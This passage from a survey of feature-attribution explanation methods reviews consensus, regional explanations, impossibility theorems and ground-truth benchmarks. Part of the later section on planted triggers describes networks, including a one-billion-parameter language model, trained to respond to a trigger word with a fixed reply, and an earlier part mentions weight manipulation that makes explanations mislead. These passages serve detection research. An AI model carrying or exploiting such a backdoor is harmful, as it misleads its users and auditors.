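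People still combine attributions. *MESD* (2026) uses a weighted average of methods such as SHAP and LIME to stabilise a measure of fairness. *WISCA* (2025) proposes a weighted consensus for tabular data that gives less weight to attributions when the model's prediction was far from the true value. However, *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives*, an audit of credit-risk explanations from August 2026, argues that averaging two rankings with different orders gives a third that is "not the consensus of anything". If the methods agree on which features matter but not on their order, reporting the features as a set would be more defensible. For a rejected applicant, a short unordered list of reasons may well be enough.

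### Explaining one region at a time

Regional explanations leave the model unchanged but narrow the group of cases with which each prediction is compared. Herbinger, Laberge and colleagues (2026), in *GRANITE*, trace disagreement to two causes, interactions between features and correlations between them. Their example is the model

$$f(x) = 3x_1x_2 + x_3 + 2x_4$$

The features $x_2$ and $x_3$ are each −1 or 1 with equal probability, $x_1$ averages 0, and $x_4$ is normally distributed around $x_3$. In the example case, $x_1 = x_2 = x_3 = 1$ and $x_4 = 2$.

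Methods disagree about $x_1$ because of the interaction. If a method reveals $x_1$ alone and averages over the other features, $x_1$ scores 0, because $x_2$ is −1 as often as 1 and the effect cancels out. If a method instead removes $x_1$ from the complete input, it takes away the whole product, so $x_1$ scores 3. SHAP divides the product equally between the two features, so $x_1$ scores 1.5.

The correlation causes disagreement about $x_4$. Some methods fill in the absent features with values from the whole dataset, which gives $x_4$ a score of 4. Others use only values that are plausible given $x_4$. When $x_4$ is 2, $x_3$ is almost certainly 1, so these methods also credit $x_4$ for $x_3$ and give it a score of about 4.96.

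Both disagreements disappear if we restrict the methods to cases with $x_2 = 1$ and $x_3 = 1$. The model is then $3x_1 + 1 + 2x_4$, with no interaction, and $x_4$ no longer carries information about $x_3$.

| Feature and method | Score, whole dataset | Score, region with $x_2 = x_3 = 1$ |
|---|---|---|
| $x_1$, revealed alone | 0 | 3 |
| $x_1$, SHAP | 1.5 | 3 |
| $x_1$, removed from the complete input | 3 | 3 |
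| $x_4$, revealed alone, absent features from all cases | 4 | 2 |
| $x_4$, revealed alone, absent features from plausible cases | 4.96 | 2 |

Herbinger and colleagues prove the general version. If two methods fill in absent features in the same way, the difference between their scores for feature $i$ is

$$a_i - b_i = \sum_{S \ni i,\; |S| \ge 2} w_S\, \Delta(S)$$

where $\Delta(S)$ is the part of the output that depends on all the features in $S$ jointly and $w_S$ is a weight set by the two methods. Without interactions, the difference is zero. Another theorem covers methods that differ only in how they fill in absent features, and there the difference vanishes if the features are independent within the region.

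Herbinger and colleagues find the regions by growing a decision tree. At each step they try several split points for every feature, recompute both explanations on each side of the split, and keep the split that leaves the least disagreement. They tested this on a model that predicts hourly bicycle rentals. The tree split the data by working day and hour, which makes sense because rentals peak at rush hour on working days and in the afternoon on other days. Across three types of model and four pairs of explanations, one level of splits left 21 to 42 percent of the original disagreement on test data, and three levels left 2 to 16 percent.

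Earlier regional methods were designed for parts of the same goal. VINE and CohEx cluster similar explanations. REPID, GADGET and FD-Trees split the data to reduce interactions, and transformation trees split it to reduce correlations. Herbinger and colleagues show that all of these methods are special cases of their framework.

This is probably the most informative way to reduce disagreement, because the splits show what caused it. But the score of 2 for $x_4$ matches neither of the original scores. The average of $x_4$ is 0 in the whole dataset and 1 in the region, so the score the methods now agree on compares the case with the region instead of the whole dataset. The framework also covers only methods that score features by removing them, which leaves out the gradient and SmoothGrad. When effects vary smoothly, the tree may need so many regions that the result is hard to read.

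Aswani and Shetty (2024), in *Explainable News Summarization*, applied the idea to language models that summarise news. They compared LIME, Gradient SHAP, DeepLIFT and attention weights on 500 articles from each of two collections, scoring each sentence. They then grouped each article's sentences by meaning, had the model summarise each group separately, and explained those summaries. On articles from CNN and the Daily Mail, feature agreement between attention and Gradient SHAP for the top four sentences rose from 0.33 to 0.67.

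Much of that gain could be due to chance, because random choices overlap more when there are fewer sentences to choose from. Two random choices of four sentences agree on average on 20 percent of them in an article of 20 sentences, but on 67 percent in a group of six. Rank correlation, which averages zero by chance at any length, did not improve. For attention and DeepLIFT on the BBC articles, it fell from 0.64 to 0.43. Aswani and Shetty call their hypothesis partially supported. Unlike GRANITE, their procedure also changes the input and the summary, so the new explanations no longer concern the original output.

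### Agreement is not accuracy

Methods can agree because they share a formula, such as the linear fit behind LIME and KernelSHAP, so agreement between related methods is weaker evidence that they are right than agreement between unrelated ones. They can also share a flaw, as when the gradient and gradient times input both give a saturated feature no credit.

Someone who trains a model can deliberately change its weights so that several methods give the same misleading explanation. Rieger and Hansen found that averaging made explanations harder to manipulate by altering the image, partly because an attack on one method transfers poorly to others. But they also report that when an attacker can change the network's weights, as in work by Heo and colleagues, the attack carries over to every explanation method considered.

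Removing disagreement can also discard useful information. *On the Disagreement in Perturbation-based xAI* treats strong disagreement as a warning not to trust a single explanation without further checks. *Why do explanations fail?* notes that auditors have used disagreement as a sign that the classifier itself is not robust. *Position* (2026), a paper on the stability of explanations, objects that methods such as Schwarzschild and colleagues' are based on the assumption that consensus is always desirable and achievable.

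Proponents often claim less than this criticism assumes. Schwarzschild and colleagues say that consensus alone does not make a model more interpretable, and recommend using explanations alongside other checks. *XALIGN* (2026) presents a tool for comparing explanations visually, which displays contradictions as diagnostic signals. In its analysis of the German Credit data, TreeSHAP, KernelSHAP and LIME showed similar patterns for loan duration and credit amount. The paper accepts that this does not prove the learned relationship correct, but takes it as evidence that the pattern is not an artefact of one technique. This inference is reasonable, though TreeSHAP and KernelSHAP both estimate Shapley values, so the three methods do not provide three independent pieces of evidence.

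The view is most defensible when it treats agreement as one property among several. *EEG-Xplain* (2026), a framework for explaining models of brain recordings, reports the average rank correlation between methods alongside separate measures of faithfulness. It suggests using the faithfulness measures to choose a method when the methods disagree. These measures are at least as necessary when the methods agree, because a flaw the methods share would not show up as disagreement.

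## The view that attribution cannot answer what users ask

Two saliency methods can agree with each other, pass the randomization tests and still not answer a user's question. Some researchers expect this. All these methods return one score per feature, and people draw conclusions that need more information than the scores contain. On this view, refining the methods will not help much, because an extended method also returns one score per feature.

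*Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization* (Srinivas and Fleuret, 2019) gives the example of a bicycle in a photograph. People can still identify the bicycle if any single pixel is missing, but they struggle if a whole wheel is gone. The wheel is important even though no single pixel in it is, so its importance cannot be worked out from that of its pixels.

A score also shows where an important feature is, but not what it is. *Signal or noise?*, a 2026 evaluation of saliency methods on electrocardiograms, points out that a highlighted T-wave (the bump that follows the main spike of each heartbeat) could refer to the wave's height, its shape or the QT interval, a measure of timing. The heatmap does not distinguish these, although they mean different things to a cardiologist.

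### The impossibility theorem

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2024), in *Impossibility theorems for feature attribution*, turned this complaint into a theorem about methods that are complete and linear, such as Integrated Gradients and SHAP. The completeness property described earlier extends to a set of reference inputs, where the scores add up to the difference between the model's output and its average output over the set:

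$$\sum_i a_i = f(x) - \mathbb{E}_{x'}\big[f(x')\big]$$

Linearity means that the attribution for a sum of two models is the sum of their attributions.

The user in the theorem has an attribution for one input and wants to know how the model behaves near that input. For example, a rejected loan applicant may want to know whether a slightly higher income would raise the score. Consider three models that use only income $t$, measured in some unit. The applicant's income is 2 and the reference is 0.

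| Model | Output at 0 | Output at 2 | Integrated Gradients score at 2 | Output at 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $t/2$ | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1.25 |
| $\min(t, 1)$ | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| $\min(t, 3-t)$ | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |

With a single feature, completeness alone fixes the score at $f(2) - f(0) = 1$ for all three models. The score therefore cannot be used to tell them apart, even though a small rise in income helps the applicant under the first model, changes nothing under the second and hurts under the third.

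The theorem states this as a limit on hypothesis tests. Suppose a test reads the score $a$ and answers "a higher income helps" with probability $h(a)$. Let $p_1$ be the lowest probability of a correct answer over all models for which the statement is true, and $p_0$ the lowest over all models for which the alternative is true. If a model of each kind has the same score $a$, then $p_1 \le h(a)$ and $p_0 \le 1 - h(a)$, so

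$$p_1 + p_0 \le 1$$

A test based on the attribution can do no better than guessing, in the sense that its sensitivity and specificity add up to at most 1. A coin flip also reaches 1 (1/2 + 1/2), as does always answering "it helps" (1 + 0).

The proof therefore needs such a pair of models to exist, so the theorem assumes that the model class is rich enough. The class must contain models that behave in either way near the input and differ elsewhere by just enough to cancel the effect on the score. Some of the reference inputs must also lie outside the neighbourhood so that the models can differ there. Bilodeau and colleagues call such classes "moderately rich" and note that neural networks easily satisfy the condition. The third model in the table, for instance, is a network with one ReLU unit, since $\min(t, 3-t) = t - 2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(t - 1.5)$.

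The same argument applies to models with many features because Integrated Gradients and SHAP are linear. In an additive model, where each feature contributes through its own function, both methods score each feature as if its function were the whole model. One can therefore replace a rising function with a falling one without changing any score.

A large score can be as misleading as a small one. For the model $\min(100t, 100)$, an income of 2 gets a score of 100, although the output is flat there. Bilodeau and colleagues apply the result to three common uses of attributions: describing how a model behaves near an input, checking whether it relies on a spurious feature, and advising people how to get a different decision (recourse).

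The theorem shows that meeting its two requirements does not support certain inferences. Surveys sometimes misdescribe it. Sarpong and Commey, for example, summarise it as proof that no method can satisfy a small set of reasonable requirements at once, which makes disagreement unavoidable. But Integrated Gradients satisfies both of the theorem's requirements. Moreover, two methods could agree perfectly on all three models above without helping the applicant.

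The plain gradient is not complete, so the theorem does not cover it. In the example it correctly gives 0.5, 0 and −1. Bilodeau and colleagues also identify conditions under which the gradient succeeds. The gradient is less reliable over wider ranges, because a function can rise at the input and fall a short distance away.

Integrated Gradients corrects the gradient's failure on saturated features but loses the gradient's information about local behaviour, which later extensions don't restore. Expected Gradients, which averages over many reference inputs, is still complete and linear, so the theorem also applies to it. Guided Integrated Gradients is not linear, because its path depends on the model's gradients. But with one feature there is only one direct path from 0 to 2, so the three models still get the same score.

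### Two properties that no attribution combines

Srinivas and Fleuret had reached a related result five years earlier. They considered piecewise-linear models, which follow one linear formula in each region of the input space, as ReLU networks do. They wanted an attribution to have two properties:

- Weak dependence: within a region, the attribution depends only on the region's linear formula, so it is the same for every input there.
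- Completeness: the attribution and the input together determine the model's output. This is broader than the usual requirement that the scores add up.

They show that no method can have both in general. A linear formula with $n$ features has $n$ slopes and a constant, which makes $n+1$ numbers, while an attribution has only $n$. With one feature, $2x+3$ and $2x+5$ have the same slope, so an attribution that returns the slope cannot recover the output. (Strictly, one could pack two numbers into one by interleaving their digits, but no usable saliency map does that.)

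Integrated Gradients has completeness and gives up weak dependence. Their example is a function equal to $x_1 + 3x_2$ when both features are at most 1, $3x_1 + x_2$ when both are above 1, and 0 otherwise. With a reference of $(0,0)$, the scores are:

| Input | Score of $x_1$ | Score of $x_2$ |
|---|---|---|
| (1.5, 1.5) | 2.5 | 3.5 |
| (2, 2) | 4 | 4 |
| (4, 4) | 10 | 6 |

The same formula applies at all three inputs, so the output is three times as sensitive to $x_1$ as to $x_2$ at each of them. But the feature with the higher attribution score changes from $x_2$ to $x_1$ as the input moves away from the reference. Srinivas and Fleuret call the first two attributions counter-intuitive. The scores are correct as shares of the total rise from zero, so this is a problem only for someone who reads them as sensitivities. Many users probably do, since heatmaps don't come with a warning against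 that reading.

The gradient, by contrast, does not depend on the constant, so adding 100 to the bias of the network's output changes every output but leaves every gradient the same. Srinivas and Fleuret count this as the gradient failing the randomization test for that parameter.

Their remedy is to give scores to the network's biases as well as to its inputs. For a ReLU network with biases $b$, they prove that

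$$f(x) = \sum_i x_i\,\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i} + \sum_k b_k\,\frac{\partial f}{\partial b_k}$$

The input gradients and the terms of the second sum together form the full-gradient, which has both properties. For the saturating function $1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1-x)$ at $x = 2$, the input contributes 0, the outer constant contributes 1 and the inner constant contributes 0. These contributions add up to the whole output without requiring a reference input.

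The benefit to the user is less clear. A loan applicant who learns that the score came from a constant inside the network has a correct explanation that does not mention income. In image networks, the biases of a convolutional layer at least correspond to positions in the picture, so Srinivas and Fleuret combine them into a single map, FullGrad. They report that it beat competing methods on two removal tests. But to draw the map they take absolute values, rescale each layer and add the results, so the scores no longer sum to the output. FullGrad again gives one number per pixel, so by their own result it cannot have both properties, and they describe it as an approximation.

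### Behaviour on inputs nobody has tried

Critics also argue more broadly, without relying on a theorem, that engineers usually want to know what a model will do on inputs it has not yet received, especially unusual ones. An attribution describes one input they already have, and they can see directly what the model did with it. If maps of 50 gazelle photographs all highlight the animal, they don't show what the network would do with a gazelle in a living room. Similarly, a map that highlights a trigger, a pattern that someone has trained the network to respond to, doesn't show which other images would set off the same response.

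The critics add that an engineer could learn as much by sorting the test inputs by the model's response and looking for what inputs with similar responses have in common. If every photograph the network calls a gazelle contains dry grass, the engineer can see that without attribution.

This argument is persuasive against using a few heatmaps to certify that a model is safe, and the polynomial case in *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* supports it. But attributions are more useful as a source of hypotheses than this argument implies. If a map highlights the grass, an engineer can test gazelles on other backgrounds. Ziegler and colleagues used attributions in roughly this way in 2022, when scores on the words of a text helped people find small edits that fooled a language classifier. The process took a lot of human effort and worked only close to the original text. Experiments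 with users are needed to determine whether attributions help people predict a model's behaviour more generally.

### Simpler models and narrower questions

The theorem is also narrower than its title suggests, because it concerns a user who knows only that the model belongs to a rich class. Knowing more can make the attribution informative. In a linear model, Integrated Gradients gives feature $i$ the score $a_i = w_i(x_i - x'_i)$, so the user can divide by the distance from the reference and recover the slope exactly. If a lender has built a model of separate feature effects in which each effect either always rises or always falls, the sign of a score also settles the direction. An applicant with an above-reference income and a positive score can infer that the output rises with income, at least somewhere between the reference and the applicant's own income, and never falls, so the third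 model in the table could not occur.

Attribution can fail even on simple functions. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) presents its own impossibility result for very simple functions with only one group of correlated features, and argues that failure on these is more surprising than failure on complex functions. For example, with $f(x_1, x_2) = x_1x_2$ at $(1,1)$, setting either feature to zero lowers the output by 1, and so does setting both to zero. To predict all three changes by addition, the two scores would each have to be 1 but also sum to 1.

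*Sum-of-Parts* proposes scoring groups of features instead of single ones. In this example, a score of 1 for the pair correctly describes what happens when both features are removed, and the grouping shows that they work together. Grouping would also suit the bicycle wheel. It addresses the complaint about one score per feature, but someone then has to find the right groups.

The theorem is also about the worst case. It requires only one pair of models that share a score but behave differently, and networks trained on real data might seldom form such pairs. Bilodeau and colleagues extend the analysis to the average case, which requires an assumption about how often different models arise, and they also ran experiments on eight datasets. Someone who uses SHAP to advise applicants therefore needs evidence that it works for that kind of model and advice, because the method's axioms provide none.

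Finally, a complete method directly answers some questions. If a lender wants to assign each feature a share of the gap between an applicant's score and the average score, SHAP does this by construction, and the theorem does not apply to that use.

### Rebuilding attribution without the axioms

Taimeskhanov and Garreau (2025), in *Feature Attribution from First Principles*, blame the axioms, which they conclude are too restrictive. They prove that any method satisfying completeness, linearity and a third axiom, under which a feature that never affects the output scores zero, must give scores close to gradient times input when the model is smooth and nearly linear. For $n$ features scaled to lie between 0 and 1, the gap is at most $LnM/2$, where $M$ is the largest curvature of the model and $L$ measures how strongly the method reacts to changes in the model.

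They suggest that the result extends to ReLU networks if one smooths the kinks. But a slightly smoothed kink has very large curvature, so the bound allows almost any gap. Gradient times input and Integrated Gradients can differ on a ReLU network, as we saw earlier with $\min(x,1)$.

Their alternative keeps only linearity. They start with the simplest models they can think of, which return 1 inside a box and 0 outside it, and choose an attribution for each box. Since sums of boxes can approximate any continuous function, this choice determines the attribution for every continuous model:

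$$a_i = \int f(y)\, d\mu_{i,x}(y)$$

Here $\mu_{i,x}$ is a set of weights over possible inputs $y$. The weights can differ for each feature $i$ and each explained input $x$, and choosing an attribution method means choosing them. In the first worked example, a feature's score is the average output when that feature keeps its value and all the others vary over their whole range.

Taimeskhanov and Garreau mention the impossibility theorem only briefly, describing its assumptions as possibly "too general", and do not prove that their framework avoids the problem. The theorem does not cover methods that drop completeness. But with the weights from their first example, the score in a one-feature model is just the output, so the three income models, rescaled to fit the framework, would all get a score of 1 again.

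Other weights would separate them. The framework allows negative weights, so one could assign +1 to the applicant with an income of 2.5 and −1 to the applicant with their actual income of 2. The attribution is then $f(2.5) - f(2)$, which gives 0.25, 0 and −0.5. This answers the applicant's question, but only because someone chose the weights to match it. Anyone who can run the model twice can calculate the same difference without an attribution method.

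### Querying the model directly

Bilodeau and colleagues similarly argue that once a user has defined the task, running the model repeatedly on relevant inputs can outperform many complex attribution methods. For example, a user can check whether a higher income would change a decision by raising the income in the input and running the model again.

They also analyse how many queries this takes. For a simple case, suppose a behaviour occurs in at least a share $p$ of the inputs near the applicant. The chance that $m$ random queries all miss it is at most $(1-p)^m$. If $p$ is 5 percent, 100 queries all miss it less than 1 percent of the time. A rarer behaviour can need many more queries. An exhaustive search quickly becomes impossible as features are added, since trying every combination of 10 values for 20 features takes $10^{20}$ queries.

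Querying the model directly works well for loan decisions and other tabular problems with a few features that people can change. It works less well for images, where it is hard to say which changes to thousands of pixels are relevant, and an attribution may narrow the search. Direct queries also require a definite question, so an engineer who wants to know what the network used in general cannot find out from two runs of the model.

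Some questions are about the data rather than the model, and neither attributions nor queries can settle them. *Explainable AI needs formalization* (2026) discusses suppressor variables, which have no statistical association with the target but help a model remove noise from another feature. Suppose a hospital weighs patients under blankets of different weights, and a model subtracts the blanket's weight from the reading. The blanket's weight is unrelated to the patient's, but the model has to use it, and the gradient gives it a score of −1. The paper lists the gradient, LIME, SHAP and Integrated Gradients among the methods that give such variables non-zero importance. Those scores describe the model correctly, and querying the model would confirm them. But a user who concluded from them that heavier blankets go with lighter patients would be wrong, and would need the data to rule that out.

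## Whether methods recover features known to matter

The four views disagree first about whether there is a correct attribution to compare a method with. If some methods are wrong, researchers should be able to build a case with a known answer and show that those methods miss it. But if the methods measure different things, the result should depend on which of those things the known answer describes. Koenen and Wright's simulations were one test against a known answer. Other researchers have created such tests by building models by hand, writing rules for the labels, cutting connections inside networks and planting triggers.

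### Predicting the label and affecting the output

An answer key can list the features that predict the label or the features that the model used. These are often the same, but a model may not use every predictive feature, and it may use some that don't predict the label.

| | The model uses it | The model does not use it |
|---|---|---|
| Predicts the label | A watermark found mostly on dog pictures, in a network that relies on it | The animal, in a network that goes only by the watermark |
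| Does not predict the label | The blanket's weight in the hospital example | A region with no connection to the output |

Confusing the two can make a faithful method look wrong. In *XAI-Units*, Lee, Wong and colleagues (2025) trained networks to recognise shapes pasted onto textured backgrounds. In one set of pictures, every shape appeared equally often on every background, and Integrated Gradients put 95 percent of its attribution on the shape. In another set, particular shapes tended to appear on particular backgrounds. The network trained on those pictures apparently learned to rely on the background, and Integrated Gradients put only 53 percent of its attribution on the shape. Gradient times input and DeepLIFT gave similar results.

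Because the label names the shape, a benchmark might count only attribution on the shape as correct. It would then give all three methods lower scores on the second network for showing that the network used the background. A program that traced the shape in every picture without using the network would get a perfect score. Lee and colleagues interpret the drop as a sign that the network relied on the background, although their results table labels a higher share as better. Swapping the backgrounds at test time would confirm how much the network relied on them.

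### Models built by hand

XAI-Units also contains small networks whose weights Lee and colleagues set by hand, so that each network shows one kind of behaviour. In most cases, the correct score for a feature is the change in output when that feature is set to zero. Features that act together are set to zero in a fixed order. The table gives the mean squared error of three methods, where 0 is perfect.

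| Behaviour of the network | Gradient times input | Integrated Gradients | Sampled Shapley values |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adds up weighted features | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| One feature sets the weight of another | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.073 |
| One feature cancels another | 0.175 | 0.175 | 0.055 |
| A value of zero changes the output | 11.899 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| Logical AND | 0.094 | 0.000 | 0.010 |
| Logical OR | 3.287 | 0.000 | 0.010 |

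Some of these errors depend on the answer key. Suppose a client's salary has a weight of 1 if the client is young and 3 if the client is old. An old client with a salary of 2 gets an output of 6. In the answer key, the age group changes from young to old first, while the salary is still zero, so the age group scores 0 and the salary scores 6. In the opposite order, the salary adds 2 and the age group then adds 4. The Shapley value averages the two orders and gives the salary 4 and the age group 2. XAI-Units counts the Shapley scores as an error, although both these scores and the key's add up to 6 and describe the network correctly.

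For features that cancel each other, the key reverses the order, adding the number first and the cancelling feature second. Nothing in the networks requires either order. The key also treats zero as absence, which conflicts with one of the paper's examples. Lee and colleagues want a heart rate of 0 to receive a non-zero score, because it means that the heart has stopped. But replacing 0 with 0 changes nothing, so the correct score by their formula is 0.

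The hand-built networks are more convincing as a check on software. One of them has features that raise the scores of all classes equally and so cannot affect the predicted probabilities. DeepLIFT should assign these features an attribution of zero, but the version in Captum, a popular software library, had an average error of 62.9. Lee and colleagues traced the error to a normalisation step that Captum applied when explaining the final probabilities. DeepLIFT's inventors had recommended that step for explaining the class scores from which the probabilities are calculated. After Lee and colleagues corrected this, the error was 0.

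### Labels that follow logical rules

In *Saliency Maps are Ambiguous*, Schwenke and Atzmueller (2025) trained networks on 21 ANDOR datasets, whose labels follow logical rules that combine AND, OR and XOR. XOR is true when exactly one of its inputs is true. Each dataset also contains inputs that have no bearing on the label.

The rule determines which inputs are needed to work out the label. If an AND of two inputs is true, both are needed. If it is false, one false input is enough, even when both are false. Schwenke and Atzmueller therefore distinguish the smallest set of inputs that determines the label from the set of all inputs with relevant information. A method that highlights only one of two false inputs has still found enough to explain the label.

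Schwenke and Atzmueller tested 14 methods on networks that classified every held-out example correctly. In their main test, an explanation fails if a needed input scores below the highest-scored irrelevant one. With two needed and two irrelevant inputs, for example, random scores would fail five times out of six. Integrated Gradients had the lowest failure rate, 26 percent when both classes count equally, and a version of LRP for Transformers had the highest, 53 percent. No method was reliable on any type of rule, and all of them had trouble with XOR. If anything, these rates understate how often the methods fail, because the researchers handled negative scores in whichever way gave each method the fewest failures.

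It is less clear that the methods misdescribe the networks. A network can get every label right without following the rule exactly, because its output is a real number that an irrelevant input can change without changing the predicted class. A method that gives this input a score may be describing the network correctly. Schwenke and Atzmueller acknowledge that they can only approximate the network's reasoning, but still expect the relevant inputs to rank highest. That expectation is reasonable for a user who wants to learn the rule, but a method's failure to meet it is weaker evidence that the method is unfaithful to the network.

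### Image regions that cannot affect the output

*Towards Better Understanding Attribution Methods* (Rao, Böhle and Schiele, 2022) avoids this uncertainty by changing how the network is connected. It arranges four photographs in a two-by-two grid, runs each one separately through the convolutional layers and gives each its own final classifier. The classifier for the top-left photograph therefore cannot respond to the other three. For that classifier, the slope, the effect of removal and the share of the output are all zero outside the top-left photograph, so a method meant to measure any of these is wrong if it attributes anything there.

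They scored each map by the share of positive attribution that fell in the correct cell $C$:

$$\frac{\sum_{i \in C} \max(a_i, 0)}{\sum_{i} \max(a_i, 0)}$$

A perfect map scores 1, and one that spreads its attribution evenly over the grid scores 0.25. To make the test harder, the bottom-right photograph showed the same class as the top-left one. Grad-CAM highlighted both, because it averages the gradients over the whole picture before weighting the grids of activations. It therefore marked features typical of the class in the bottom-right photograph, which could not have affected the output.

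The gradient, gradient times input, Integrated Gradients and guided backpropagation were nearly perfect, since no signal can travel back along a missing connection. Occlusion also did well. RISE, which averages results over many random masks, did poorly because pixels in the wrong cells share masks with pixels in the right one.

Of the four designs, this one has the most certain ground truth, but only for regions that cannot affect the prediction. A method could copy the top-left photograph into its map and still pass, and guided backpropagation, which tends to reproduce the input, did pass. Rao and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot judge the scores inside the correct cell.

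They also ran an older grid test that leaves the connections in place. One of their grids contained two dogs of different breeds, and features of one dog influenced the score for the other's breed. A map for one breed's score fails this test if it highlights the other dog, although it may correctly show what the network used.

### Planted triggers

Casper and colleagues (2023) tested 16 methods on networks trained to respond to a trigger inserted into an image. They measured the average absolute difference per pixel between each method's map and a mask that was 1 on the trigger and 0 elsewhere. Their controls were an edge detector and a blank map. Most methods usually came closer to the mask than the edge detector did, but all except one almost always did worse than the blank map. The exception was a fairly simple method that Zeiler and Fergus introduced in 2013.

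The result sounds devastating, but the blank map is a stronger competitor on this measure than it looks. Suppose a trigger covers 4 pixels of a 100-pixel image. The blank map is wrong by 1 on each of those pixels, so its average error is 0.04. Now take a map that gives each trigger pixel 0.5 and every other pixel 0.05. A viewer would spot the trigger at once, since it is ten times as bright as the rest, but the error is

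$$\frac{4 \times 0.5 + 96 \times 0.05}{100} = 0.068$$

The faint background adds more error than finding the trigger removes. But a map that highlighted only one trigger pixel would have an error of 0.03, lower than the blank map's. The comparison is good evidence that most of the methods spread attribution well beyond the trigger, but not good evidence that people could not use them to find it. Checking how often the trigger pixels rank highest would test more directly whether people could.

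Lee and colleagues fine-tuned a language model with one billion parameters to give a fixed reply whenever the prompt contained the trigger word "Bumfuzzle". In the version they trained most aggressively, removing one token at a time put all the attribution on the trigger, while Integrated Gradients put 4 percent there. In a milder version, no method put more than 8 percent on it. Other words could also have affected the milder model's output, so knowing the trigger may not be enough to know the full correct attribution.

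### Watermarks and brightness

In *Feature salience*, Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026) re-examined a well-known success of saliency methods. In 2019, Lapuschkin and colleagues had found that LRP highlighted a photographer's watermark in images that a network was classifying as horses or cars. The watermark was more common in one class, and they concluded that LRP had revealed a shortcut in the network. Clark and colleagues asked whether LRP would have highlighted the watermark even without such a shortcut.

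They took 4,800 pictures of cats and 4,800 of dogs and made three versions of the dataset. In the first, 80 percent of the dogs and 20 percent of the cats had a translucent watermark, so it helped predict the label. In the second, half of each class had it, and in the third, none did. They trained small convolutional networks on each version. The networks trained on the first version clearly used the watermark. Their AUROC, the chance that a random dog gets a higher dog score than a random cat, dropped from 0.92 to 0.79 when the watermark was equally common in both classes.

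They then explained each network's predictions for the same test pictures with and without the watermark, and calculated its relative importance:

$$\frac{\frac{1}{|W|}\sum_{i \in W}|a_i|}{\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}|a_i|}$$

Here $W$ is the set of watermark pixels and $n$ is the number of pixels in the picture. A value of 2 means a watermark pixel gets twice the average score. Before running the tests, they set out what results they would expect under three explanations. If the scores depend on usefulness for the task, the first group of networks should have much higher values than the second. If they depend on novelty, only the networks that had never seen a watermark should have high values. If they depend on salience (how much something stands out visually), all three groups should have high values whenever the watermark is present.

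The table shows the averages for cat pictures with the watermark. Deconvolution is a relative of guided backpropagation.

| Method | Watermark mostly on dogs in training | Equally on both | None in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deconvolution | 1.38 | 1.36 | 1.82 |
| Integrated Gradients | 1.89 | 1.72 | 2.44 |
| Gradient SHAP | 1.87 | 1.70 | 2.38 |
| LRP-$\epsilon$ | 1.97 | 1.76 | 2.32 |
| LRP-$\alpha\beta$ | 2.11 | 1.77 | 3.18 |

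Without the watermark, the values for cats were between 0.99 and 1.24. With the watermark, an edge detector gave 1.79 and the raw image gave 1.40. Across all three kinds of training, the presence of the watermark explained 45 to 67 percent of the variation in relative importance, depending on the method, while whether the watermark had been useful in training explained only 2 to 3 percent. The results were similar when the watermark's position varied.

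Clark and colleagues then reversed the colour encoding, so that 1 meant dark and 0 meant bright, and trained new networks. The pictures and the accuracy stayed essentially the same. But with Gradient SHAP and LRP-$\epsilon$, the watermark now lowered the relative importance of its area instead of raising it. The same happened with Integrated Gradients for the two kinds of network trained on images with watermarks. Deconvolution and LRP-$\alpha\beta$ still gave the watermark more importance, probably because they respond more to its edges.

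The second experiment used 15,000 pictures of animals and 15,000 of vehicles, each split into hue, lightness and saturation. The first version of the dataset darkened half the animal pictures and brightened half the vehicle pictures. The second darkened a quarter of each class and brightened another quarter, and the third gave every picture the same distribution of lightness. Networks trained on the first version relied heavily on lightness, and their AUROC fell from 0.97 to 0.64 when lightness no longer predicted the class. But four of the five methods gave lightness a larger share of the attribution in brighter pictures and a smaller share in darker ones, however the network had been trained. The fifth, deconvolution, gave lightness extra weight in both darkened and brightened pictures, and only for the networks that had learned to use lightness.

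Clark and colleagues conclude that the scores depend more on salience than on usefulness for the task, and that what the network learned has only a minor effect. The first conclusion is well supported for these methods and networks. A highlighted watermark in one of these maps is very little evidence that the network learned a shortcut.

The second part is harder to establish, because a watermark can be useless for the task and still affect the output. The networks trained without watermarks had an AUROC of 0.90 on clean pictures and 0.87 when half the pictures had a watermark. The watermark therefore changed some of their outputs, so a high score for it could be faithful. Clark and colleagues point out that a network trained with equally common watermarks may also use the watermark pixels to infer what the animal underneath looks like. One could separate salience from use by measuring how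 much the watermark changes each network's output and checking whether the attribution changes with it.

The results with reversed colours are better evidence against the methods, although part of the effect comes from the reference input. As in the tests by Kindermans and colleagues, reversing the colours meant that a reference of zero represented white instead of black, so Integrated Gradients and Gradient SHAP assigned less importance to the bright watermark. This happens at the default settings that many people use. The study did not include the plain gradient, Grad-CAM, Occlusion or LIME, so its conclusion may not hold for them.

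### Ordinary models and extended methods

Rankings from constructed cases do not reliably carry over to other networks. For each hand-built network, XAI-Units has an ordinary network trained on the same data. On the hand-built OR network, gradient times input had a much larger error than KernelSHAP (3.287 versus 0.352), but on the trained one its error was smaller (0.066 versus 0.180). Results also vary with architecture. On the pictures with balanced backgrounds, Integrated Gradients put 95 percent of its attribution on the shape for a convolutional network but 68 percent for a vision transformer. Most of the networks in these studies are also tiny by current standards.

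A fault that follows from a method's formula is more likely to carry over to ordinary photographs. Grad-CAM averages gradients over the whole picture in any network, so it can highlight the wrong one of two similar objects in an ordinary photograph. Layer-CAM, an extension that drops this averaging, did not highlight the repeated photograph in the disconnected grid. Grad-CAM++, another extension, keeps the averaging and highlighted the repeated photograph, as Grad-CAM did. On the ANDOR data, Grad-CAM++ missed needed inputs in 50 percent of cases, compared with 46 percent for Grad-CAM.

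Integrated Gradients has the best record against a simpler method. It matched or beat gradient times input on all seven hand-built networks with an answer key, and had a lower average error on six of the seven trained ones. Some of these gaps were small compared with the variation between runs. The answer keys compare the input with a reference, as Integrated Gradients does, so these results are evidence that it is better at making that comparison, but not that it measures local sensitivity better.

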